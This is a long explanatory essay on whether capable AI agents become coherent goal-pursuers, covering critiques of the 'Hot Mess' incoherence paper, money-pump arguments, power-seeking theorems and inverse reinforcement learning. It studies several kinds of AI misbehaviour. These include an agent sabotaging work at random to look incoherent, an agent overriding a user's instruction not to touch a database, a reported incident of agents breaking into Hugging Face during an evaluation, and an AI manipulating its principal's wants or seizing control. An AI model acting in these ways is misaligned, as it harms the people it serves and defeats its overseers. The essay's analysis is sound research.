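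The measure is therefore a poor indicator of competence, and it can rise simply because a model improves. That effect can't explain the result of comparing long and short attempts at the same question, because accuracy was about the same in both groups. But it does make the measure a poor guide to how dangerous a capable agent would be.

Failures that look random can also come from a consistent goal. Suppose a cashier steals from the till on one randomly chosen day in a hundred. If we score each day by whether the money is correct, 99% of the cashier's error comes from variance, even though the cashier's goal never changes. An agent that occasionally sabotaged its work in this way would look incoherent.

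RobertM also disputes the finding on scale. He argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as those of smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The bias of the small networks that imitated a procedure came from a lack of ability, which is different from having the wrong goal.

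In the discussion of RobertM's post, the researchers accepted that calling their measure "incoherence" had confused readers. They revised their summary to clarify that the measure concerns only how consistent a model's errors are. They also defended the paper, arguing that intelligence and inconsistent errors went together in two of their three main settings, the survey and the small imitation networks. But for language models themselves, the paper supports only the weaker claim that a larger model's errors aren't reliably more consistent.

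The researchers also replied that a model whose few errors are mostly random is safer than one whose errors are mostly systematic, because different copies of it would not pursue the same unwanted goal. This is reasonable if the errors are accidents, but the argument doesn't apply to an agent like the cashier, whose purpose stays the same even though the timing varies.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the finding that models are less consistent when they reason for longer. A long argument can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one can, whichever model produces it, so the link between length and inconsistency might come from the questions. If so, we should still expect varied errors when reasoning is long, but we couldn't infer from them that the model lacks a stable goal.

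A high error incoherence can also reflect a mix of failures that need different remedies. Suppose a user tells an agent not to change a customer database, and hours later the agent changes it in some runs but not in others. The agent may have lost track of the instruction among everything it has read since, in which case repeating the instruction just before the agent acts would help. It may not have checked whether a command would affect the database, in which case an easy way to check would help. Or it may have considered the instruction but given more weight to finishing the job, in which case neither remedy would address the cause.

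### Longer tasks and consistent preferences

Other evidence suggests that agents have become better at staying on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that agents can complete increasingly long tasks, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people.

This doesn't contradict the measurements by Hägele and colleagues, because an agent can fail less often while its remaining failures become more varied. But it somewhat weakens their forecast about what failures will look like, because an agent that can keep to a long task could also keep to a wrong goal long enough to do harm.

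In decision theory, coherence means having consistent preferences, which is different from making consistent errors. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted a utility function to their choices. They found that the fit was better for larger models than for smaller ones. A model with coherent preferences could still make random errors when acting on them. Conversely, a model that always chose the first option would behave consistently, but its apparent preferences would reverse whenever the two options swapped places.

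If larger models have more coherent preferences, the classical picture of an agent with a utility function may fit them better than it fits animals or people. However, a model that must choose between two outcomes will pick one even if it has no preference. Its choices may also be only weakly related to its actions. A person can consistently say that health matters more than money and still work through every lunch break. To show that a utility function fitted to an agent's choices guides its actions, we would have to use it to predict what the agent does in a task where no one asks about its preferences.

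The answers could also come from the model's training text, which contains many descriptions of the outcomes people prefer. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, examine a similar problem with psychological questionnaires. In an earlier study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read a description of a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers to predict how a person's score would change after the person read the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of the changes. GPT-4's answers were therefore what we would expect from a model continuing a familiar kind of text, whether or not it had anything like anxiety.

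A language model might rank outcomes consistently because the opinions in its training text are consistent. The ranking could still be harmful, because an agent that has learned what people usually prefer might act on it. We couldn't tell from its answers alone whether it would.

### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that examines what an agent does rather than what it says it prefers, adapting the outcome devaluation test that psychologists use on rats. They aim to test theories of compulsive behaviour in people, but the design is directly relevant to whether a language-model agent has goals or habits.

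The experimenters would first use rewards to train two identical copies of the agent to give certain responses to certain cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling both copies that it no longer has value or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. Finally, they would present the cues again without feedback.

If both copies stopped responding for the worthless outcome, their responses would be goal-directed with respect to that outcome. If an agent kept responding, it might have a weak record of which response earns which outcome, or a strong direct link from the cue to the response. Schulz and Scheuber propose three ways to tell these explanations apart.

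| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief with long training | Both copies keep responding | Only the copy with long training keeps responding |
| Check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome | Its knowledge is poor | Its knowledge is intact |
| Silence the link from the cue to the response | It keeps responding for the worthless outcome | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |

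The third test resembles the experiment by Manusky and colleagues, in which overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation once a drug silenced a brain region involved in habits.

The difference would matter to anyone who relies on such an agent. If the agent kept responding because it knew too little about what each action achieves, a reminder might be enough to correct it. But an agent with a strong habit could correctly explain why an action no longer served any purpose and still carry it out. More training on the original task would probably strengthen the habit, even though the agent would look more reliable until circumstances changed.

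Unlike a rat or mouse, a language model may respond like someone with a habit simply because the text it learned from describes how such people behave. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore also test a copy that had not gone through the experiment's training but had been given a description of it. If this copy kept responding in the same way, the experimenters could not tell the effect of the training from the effect of the description. They would first have to check that the copy could use such descriptions, since otherwise a lack of effect would be uninformative.

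The agent must also be able to perceive the outcome. The networks in earlier experiments never received their reward as an input, so they could not have detected it being set to zero. Points that appear in the text the agent reads would avoid this problem. But an agent might treat the points as a sign that the user is satisfied, and then making them worthless would not change its actual goal.

Schulz and Scheuber consider the silencing test the most informative, because the agent would read the same text before and after the silencing. The test requires researchers to find separate parts of the network for goals and habits, and such parts may not exist. If the agent has several context-dependent goals, as shard theory suggests, silencing one link might only let another influence take over. Arghal and colleagues failed to change an agent's moves by editing a single layer, which also suggests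 that the relevant parts could be hard to isolate.

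## Does greater capability turn an agent into an expected-utility maximiser?

Animals and people often break the axioms of expected-utility theory, and current AI systems may too. Many alignment researchers expect more capable systems to obey these axioms, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money, time or anything else it cares about. If they are right, habits and competing impulses are a temporary stage in the development of AI, and the classical picture of an agent as an expected-utility maximiser will eventually apply.

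### A money pump in pennies

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 pennies. A trader gives it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, and finally the original apple for the banana and a penny. The agent wanted every trade, but it now has the same apple and only 97 pennies. After 33 such rounds it has one penny left.

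This is a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy (here, keeping the apple) was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the early work on AI alignment, argued that capable agents will lose preferences that lead them to give up resources for nothing. Training and evolution select against waste, and an agent that notices its own waste has a reason to stop. If people could spot the mistake, an agent much more intelligent than them presumably could too. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes his summary of the argument, which says that breaking the rules of probability and decision theory leads to destructive or dominated behaviour. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently capable agent will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser.

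### What the agent might want instead

Rohin Shah objects that coherence alone doesn't make an agent pursue outcomes. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up in the same place with less money, but no one has exploited the traveller, who wanted some time in Paris. Similarly, an agent that enjoys swapping fruit may get good value for the three pennies it spends. Any behaviour, even twitching, maximises some utility function over whole histories, so we can't infer from an agent's consistency that it is trying to bring anything about.

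This matters for the common argument that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Shah imagines a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to all others. It could be slightly wrong by giving 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, which would hardly be a catastrophe. An error is dangerous when the function ranks broad outcomes and is wrong about something important, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

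Shah still thinks people are likely to build AI systems that have goals. Supporting that prediction requires evidence about engineers and their methods, which a theorem about preferences can't provide. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* concludes that Shah is broadly right, but that the issue is more complex than he thinks.

### The egg and the album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley questions whether capable agents must be coherent. He examined the theorems that writers on alignment cite to show that an agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it maximises expected utility, and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book argument shows that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but the argument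 doesn't restrict what the agent may prefer. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the axiom Thornley doubts most. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one pot will make it prefer that pot. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when a dollar comes with the egg. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences.

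The gap seems to make a money pump possible. Suppose the agent owns the egg and agrees to swap it for the album. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference between keeping the album and having the egg with a dollar less, so it may accept. It would then have the egg again but be a dollar poorer.

Unlike the agent with the fruit, however, this agent could have refused either trade without going against its preferences. Thornley therefore suggests that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. It has lost nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

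The rule would be unattractive if it sometimes made the agent choose something it liked less. Thornley proves that this can't happen if the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them and has no circular preferences. Suppose the agent gave up the egg to reach a choice between a clock and a vase, and the rule forbids the clock because it is worse than the egg. The rule does harm only if the vase is worse than the clock. But then both are worse than the egg, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept the egg.

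The alignment researcher John Wentworth had suggested the simpler rule of trading only for something strictly better. This also stops the agent from losing the dollar, but it can make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the trader offers the album for the egg, and will then give the egg and a dollar for the album. Wentworth's agent refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar. Thornley's rule depends only on what has already happened, so it doesn't seem to prevent this mistake by itself. The agent also has to look ahead and choose a plan that no other available plan beats.

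The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defended money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, thinks the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get. When the trader asks for a dollar, the free egg is no longer available, so on this view its loss gives the agent no reason to refuse. Gustafsson may be right about rationality, but Yudkowsky is predicting what capable AI systems will do, and they could follow Thornley's rule whether or not it is rational.

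Another reply is that an agent following the rule gradually starts to act as if its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped the egg for the album, it behaves as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley accepts this only for an agent that has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

An agent that fills a gap in its preferences without checking the new preference against its others can end up with circular preferences. Suppose it decides that it prefers the album to the egg, and later that it prefers the egg minus a dollar to the album. It already prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, so a trader can lead it around the circle and take its money. Checking each new preference against the others would prevent this but takes time and computation, so for an agent with many options, leaving some gaps open may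 be less work. Thornley has also proposed using such gaps to make AI systems accept being shut down.

### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point about what is logically possible but is interested in which behaviour is likely. She describes three ways coherence could matter: an agent may revise its own conflicting preferences, designers or training may favour consistent agents, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

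Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 by agreeing to evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for evening access, which the $5 membership already included. If the assistant cares about the user's money and access to the gym, it is working against its own aims and has a reason to change, even though we could invent a utility function that fits these purchases, such as one that rewards agreeing with salespeople.

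Whether an agent is coherent therefore depends on its internal preferences as well as its behaviour. Grace illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

Grace expects an agent that resolves such conflicts to end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted. A creature unsure whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to develop a new wish to ride a dolphin or twitch in a particular pattern. It will also waste fewer balls, and so become better at getting what it wants. She concludes that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards pursuing outcomes.

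This argument is better than the claim that a theorem settles the matter, but an agent can avoid waste in more than one way. Suppose the creature buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls and later sells it for ten, losing five. It would avoid this loss if it always valued the red ball at twelve blue balls. It would also avoid the loss by following Thornley's rule, because having given up fifteen blue balls for the red one, it would refuse to take ten for it. Only the first remedy moves the creature towards having a utility function. Which one an agent adopts may depend on whether it is easier to fix a value for everything or to remember what it has turned down.

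Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years, and they still make inconsistent choices in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the usual version, people first choose between these two options:

- $1 million for certain
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people prefer the second. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, the first choice implies

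*u*($1 million) > 0.89 × *u*($1 million) + 0.10 × *u*($5 million)

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*($1 million) from both sides shows that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), but the second choice implies the opposite. No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices, which together break the independence axiom.

The pressure to change may also come from an agent's owner. Suppose an AI system consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays, so it has no internal conflict to resolve. Grace points out that if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system buys one for $15 on a Tuesday, the two together could have done better. The owner then has a reason to change the system. This pushes the system towards what its owner wants, which is more useful for alignment than consistency alone.

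### Does training on outcomes make an agent care about them?

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a 2026 comment on Shah's essay. He wrote that reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so it penalises strategies that run in circles. If so, such training would also eliminate an agent that valued histories full of circular trades. He gave the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

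Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the argument must give a reason why it would. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously, for example by gathering resources. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky had often taken the first part for granted, but that training could make an agent care about outcomes. Developers increasingly reward language models when an automatic check confirms that the final result is correct, which favours models that are good at achieving results.

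To show why the first part matters, the commenter described a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market who don't care about making pretend money but love to make prices match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who wanted money could easily profit from their trades, but the teenagers get exactly what they want. A third participant objected that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who trade consistently. This objection relies on competition, Grace's third route, which works only if at least one trader wants the money.

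The argument is easier to test in two parts, and the first is weaker than it looks. Training a network on an outcome doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that outcome. The game-playing network in CoinRun received a reward only for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the right. Training removed behaviour that was wasteful in the training levels, but it couldn't remove a tendency that didn't reduce reward there. Similarly, training will penalise circular trades only if the agent encounters a circular series of offers during training.

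The Hugging Face incident is evidence that trained agents can carry out a long and difficult plan, but not that they have a single utility function. An agent whose goals depend on context could carry out the same plan while one goal was active, and it could do serious damage without having a permanent goal.

Another suggestion in the discussion of Shah's essay was that if part of an agent pursues outcomes, that part will tend to remove the other parts. People sometimes do this, as when a student who expects to want to go to a party on Friday promises on Monday to spend that evening studying with a friend. But the agent must both foresee the conflict and have some way to win it. Many people foresee that their habits will conflict with their New Year's resolutions and still break the resolutions.

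### Grey jays, hummingbirds and bees

Yudkowsky says that evolution has had the same effect as training, and that animals therefore, in most of daily life, behave as if they rank what they want. We can compare this claim with experiments that directly tested whether animals choose consistently.

The biologist Thomas Waite let grey jays take one raisin from a short way inside a tube, two from farther in or three from farther still. The jays preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but they didn't prefer one to three, so no ranking of the three options fits their choices. A bird deep inside a tube can't easily watch for predators, and the jays may have judged that one extra raisin wasn't worth the added danger but two were.

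Hummingbirds and bees show a different inconsistency, called a decoy effect. Melissa Bateson and colleagues offered wild rufous hummingbirds artificial flowers that differed in the amount and sweetness of their nectar. Adding a third, inferior flower changed the birds' preference between the original two. Sharoni Shafir and colleagues found a similar effect in honeybees and grey jays. An animal that gave each flower a fixed value would have no reason to change its preference between two flowers when a worse one was added.

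These experiments recorded choices and didn't measure whether inconsistent animals survived less well or had fewer young. Inconsistency may do little harm in the wild. A money pump needs a trader who takes back what it has sold, but a jay can't return a raisin it has eaten, and no one offers wild birds a sequence of swaps.

Some apparently inconsistent choices may even benefit the agent. Suppose a bird has time to visit either a safe bush with 6 berries or a risky bush that has 10 berries half the time and none otherwise. The risky bush averages 5 berries, so the safe one is better. If a third bush with 4 berries grows right beside the risky one, the bird can go there when the risky bush is empty, and the risky trip is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 berries on average. The bird should then switch from the safe bush to the risky one, even though the new bush is worse than either. An experimenter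 who recorded only the first bush it visited would see a decoy effect.

This can't fully explain the laboratory results if the inferior flower was no use as a fallback. But a bird or bee could carry a rule of thumb that works in the wild into an experiment where it doesn't. Hunger may also explain some of the jays' reversals, as Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio suggest.

Evolution therefore seems to remove the inconsistencies that harm animals and leave many of the others. An AI system might be under much more pressure to be consistent. If it buys and sells online, other programs can test it with millions of offers and repeat any that make them money. We should expect such a system to become consistent about prices first. It might remain inconsistent about things that no one can trade, such as how to weigh a user's privacy against convenience.

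### Does an agent have to maximise utility to seek power?

The main worry about capable maximisers is that they would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) formalises this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical that training would eliminate all other kinds of agents. His results therefore can't show that other agents would seek power, but we can see which parts of the argument need the assumption.

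In Tarsney's simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every lottery over outcomes that it could in the other, and at least one more. He considers an agent whose goals are random, meaning that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the situation with more power.

For example, suppose a robot can enter either a room where it can only make tea or a kitchen where it can make tea or coffee. If robots' preferences are random, half prefer coffee and choose the kitchen. The other half prefer tea, which they can make in either place, so suppose they toss a coin. The chance that a robot chooses the kitchen is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Survival is similar, because a destroyed robot can only do nothing, while a working one can do nothing or something else.

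The robot needs only a preference between tea and coffee for this, not full expected-utility maximisation, and sometimes it doesn't need even the preference. Suppose a third of robots prefer coffee, a third prefer tea and a third have a preferential gap between the two. If the last group also toss a coin, the chance of choosing the kitchen is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Incomplete preferences weaken the tendency to choose power but don't remove it.

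The difference is larger when gaining power is risky. Suppose tea is worth 0.5 to a maximiser, coffee is worth 0.8, and breaking down on the way to the kitchen is worth 0. The robot should go to the kitchen if the chance of breaking down is less than 37.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A robot with a gap between tea and coffee might also go, but its preferences don't require it to accept any risk. This could matter a great deal, since an AI system that tried to take control from people would usually risk being caught.

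Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its preferences won't change. An agent that expects them to change may want fewer options. A student who promises to study on Friday gives up the option of going to a party, and some of George Ainslie's pigeons learned to commit themselves to a larger, later reward. But such an agent might also seek more power now to control what it does later.

Agents that don't plan can gather resources too. The network that collected keys it didn't need had learned to collect keys in mazes where they were scarce. Training can therefore produce behaviour that looks like power-seeking even if the agent never calculates that power is useful.

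Even for a perfect maximiser, it isn't always clear which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two options. With ten possible outcomes, for example, the agent can either rule out one outcome and get one of the other nine at random, or raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12, with each of the others at 1/12.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of making one outcome likelier |
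|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The first agent wants the power to avoid a disaster, and the second wants the power to achieve something rare. We can't predict what either will choose without knowing something about its goals. Most real choices also open some possibilities and close others, so the simple definition of having more power doesn't fit them.

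The exception is an agent that could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximiser would find that power attractive, unless it already expected a very good result or trying to gain the power had serious drawbacks. Tarsney therefore thinks the idea that power is a universal aim will be much more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than that of agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals.

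An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we knew nothing about the agent's goals, we should think this dislike no more likely than a liking for power. But engineers do not choose goals at random, and they could try to train an agent to avoid taking control. Such an aversion can be consistent, so a money pump gives the agent no reason to abandon it. Competition is a greater threat to the aversion, because an agent that turns down power may lose out to one that takes it.

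## How can anyone find out what a non-rational agent wants?

An AI built to serve a person can ask what the person wants, but one built to serve a cat would have to work it out from the cat's behaviour. Cat owners do this fairly well. An owner may notice, for example, that the cat drinks only from a running tap and finishes sooner when it is alone. Because a cat wants fewer things than a person does, serving a cat might be good practice for serving a person.

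Some principals would be simpler still. The Game of Life is a simulation in which every square of a grid is either on or off, and a fixed rule sets which squares are on at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. We could train an AI to serve a glider by rewarding it when the glider moves forward and penalising it when anything disrupts the glider. The AI would learn to keep the glider's path clear. But we would have chosen this goal ourselves. If we had decided that gliders prefer to stand still, nothing about the glider would have shown that we were wrong.

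We can be right or wrong about more when we say what a cat wants, because a cat tries another door if the first is shut, walks away from food it dislikes and remembers which cupboard the good food came from. A glider does none of these things. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells, falls in between. It moves towards food and can learn to associate a temperature with it. There is probably no exact level of simplicity below which a creature has no wants for an AI to align with, but the simpler the creature, the more its "wants" depend on our interpretation. An AI that produced a dish of well-fed worms would seem to have served them, but only under our interpretation of their behaviour.

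### Working backwards from behaviour

The usual method for inferring what an agent wants is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes the agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. "Reward" here means what the agent wants, not a treat used to train it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method was originally meant to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward function to act on.

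Copying the behaviour would be simpler, but a reward function is more useful in new situations. An AI that had only copied a cat would scratch at doors, while one that knew the cat wanted to go out could open a window.

Most methods allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent usually picks the better option. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. Suppose a cat takes chicken over fish 73 times out of 100. If β is 1, the cat's utility for chicken must be about 1 higher than for fish, because 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. If β were 2, the same choices would imply a difference of only about 0.5.

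This model treats mistakes as random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. A student who goes to a party before every exam may regret it every time. An observer who expects random mistakes will conclude that the student prefers parties.

### Three explanations of a cat at a door

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about its preferences if we assume nothing about how rational it is. They divide the agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the agent's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

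A cat scratches at a closed door and then, when someone opens it, sits on the threshold. Most owners would say the cat wants to go out but is nervous. Armstrong and Mindermann's method yields three other explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

| Reward: what the cat wants | Planner: how it chooses | How an AI would serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every outcome is worth 0 | It follows a fixed routine, whatever it wants | Nothing the AI does matters |
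| To scratch when the door is shut and sit when it is open (1 for doing so, 0 for anything else) | It always takes the best action | Leave the cat alone, since it already has what it wants |
| To avoid doing exactly those things (−1 for doing so, 0 for anything else) | It always takes the worst action | Prevent the cat from doing whatever it does |

The cat can be modelled as perfectly rational with a reward function that, like the one for the robot that only twitches, rewards exactly what it does. If we reverse the sign of that reward and assume the cat minimises reward instead of maximising it, the model predicts the same behaviour but treats the cat as perfectly irrational.

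We could also say that the cat wants to play the piano, and that its planner turns this wish into scratching. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Watching the cat for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows what the cat would do in every situation. Some other ambiguities are less serious. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes neither the agent's behaviour nor its preferences. If we know an agent acts optimally, we can resolve some ambiguities by watching it in many different environments, but this doesn't work when we don't know which of its actions are mistakes.

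An AI can't easily hedge against not knowing what a cat wants. Suppose it must either open the door or keep it shut, and the right choice is worth 1 to the cat and the wrong one −1. If the AI guesses wrong, its loss relative to the right choice is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1, half the worst case, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier proof that, more generally, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

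### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often face many theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference tends to favour the three odd explanations, even though these look contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the cat does is 10,000 bits long. Adding that the cat wants nothing and simply behaves like this might take 20 more bits. The owner's explanation must reproduce the same behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than 10,000 bits. It must also specify, for every situation, how much of the behaviour comes from what the cat wants and how much from nervousness, which might take another 200 bits. The usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so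 even ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They offer evidence, but not a proof, that sensible explanations are longer. People's biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what is rational. When psychologists posed Maurice Allais's problem, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

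Even if sensible explanations turned out to be short, their opposites would be almost as short, because reversing the signs of the reward and planner takes only a few extra bits. An AI that relied on simplicity would therefore have almost no reason to prefer "the cat wants to go out and is fairly good at getting out" to "the cat wants to stay in and is fairly bad at staying in".

### Assumptions that do help

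Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a want or a mistake that observation alone can't provide. They think people share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

For example, we could assume that a cat wants certain outcomes, rather than particular movements, and gets them more often than it would by acting at random. This eliminates all three odd explanations, but it would mislead us about some of the pigeons that lose their food by pecking. In the worked example of the pigeon model, a bird refrained from pecking and got its food on only 38% of trials, so it would have got food more often by choosing at random whether to peck. An observer who made this assumption would conclude that the pigeon did not want food.

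Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. Alice may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These wants are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If we could read the program Alice follows, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to know which part of the program represents the cards. Researchers managed something like this with the cheese in a maze-running network, but a cat's brain is much harder to read.

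Slightly wrong assumptions can cause harm, because an AI may find it easier to change what its principal wants than to provide it. Suppose a day with access to the garden is worth 10 to the cat. The AI could instead drug the cat so that it wants only to lie on a cushion. The AI assigns a 1% chance to this new want counting as the cat's own, in which case the day would be worth 500. Otherwise the day would be worth 6. The expected value of drugging the cat is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94, which is more than the 10 from garden access, so the AI drugs the cat.

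Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a principal is bad at getting what it wants, even a perfectly well-informed AI could do better by taking control. Their model has no term for the principal's interest in making its own decisions.

### Models of particular mistakes

One way to add assumptions is to specify in advance the kinds of mistakes a person might make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who have false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically. Its method infers a person's preferences and biases together.

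The student who plans on Monday to study and then goes to Friday's party shows how this works. Suppose that under each model, the student chooses the action they favour at the time with probability 0.73. If the student prefers parties and makes random mistakes, the plan has probability 0.27 and the party 0.73, so the probability of both is 0.20. It is also 0.20 if the student prefers studying and makes random mistakes. But if the student values the exam more and discounts hyperbolically, the plan and the party each have probability 0.73, so the probability of both is 0.53. After four such weeks, the evidence favours hyperbolic discounting over either of the other models by about 55 to 1.

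The data can't show, however, that hyperbolic discounting is a bias. Someone could describe the same student as really caring more about whatever comes sooner. Evans and colleagues' approach leads an AI to help the student study only if the AI's designer has already classed the discounting as a mistake.

A list of known biases may also be incomplete, so in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. One approach started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. Another learned the planner from tasks in which the researchers already knew the reward, and assumed that people make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the learned planners were only approximate, and the approximation reduced accuracy by more than the method improved it.

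In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who don't yet know what they like, such as someone using a recommendation system while still discovering which films to watch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the user's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. The system can then do well by predicting that the user's favourite is whatever they chose last. But the researchers prove that no method can be sure of learning how much the user likes each kind of film, because someone who has settled on thrillers will watch them whether they find comedies almost as good or unbearable.

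The system can learn more if the user keeps making the kind of random mistakes that β describes. A user who still watches a comedy 27% of the time must either like comedies nearly as much as thrillers or be very careless. If the system knows β, it can tell which. The same mistakes mislead an observer who doesn't know what pattern they follow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of decisions is wrong, the method still produces a definite reward function, which may not be the agent's own.

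Biologists have fitted reward models to animals as well. In 2018, Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred rewards from the movements of *C. elegans* on a surface that was warmer at one end. Worms raised with food moved as if the temperature they grew up at was rewarding, while starved worms moved as if that temperature was unpleasant. In 2022, Ashwood and colleagues studied mice in a labyrinth and let the inferred rewards change over time, as they might when a thirsty mouse has drunk enough and starts to explore.

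These models summarise behaviour compactly, but they assume that the animal acts almost optimally for some reward. The same method would assign a glider in Conway's Game of Life a reward for moving diagonally. We also can't observe an animal's beliefs directly. A mouse that runs to an empty corner may like the corner, or may expect water there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore addresses only the range of actions an agent might take in new circumstances, given our uncertainty about its beliefs.

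### Making animals pay

Scientists who study animal welfare faced this problem long before AI researchers did. One of their methods is to make an animal work for something and see how much work it will do. Something the animal gives up when the required work increases slightly is probably a luxury, while something it keeps working for as the requirement rises is closer to a necessity.

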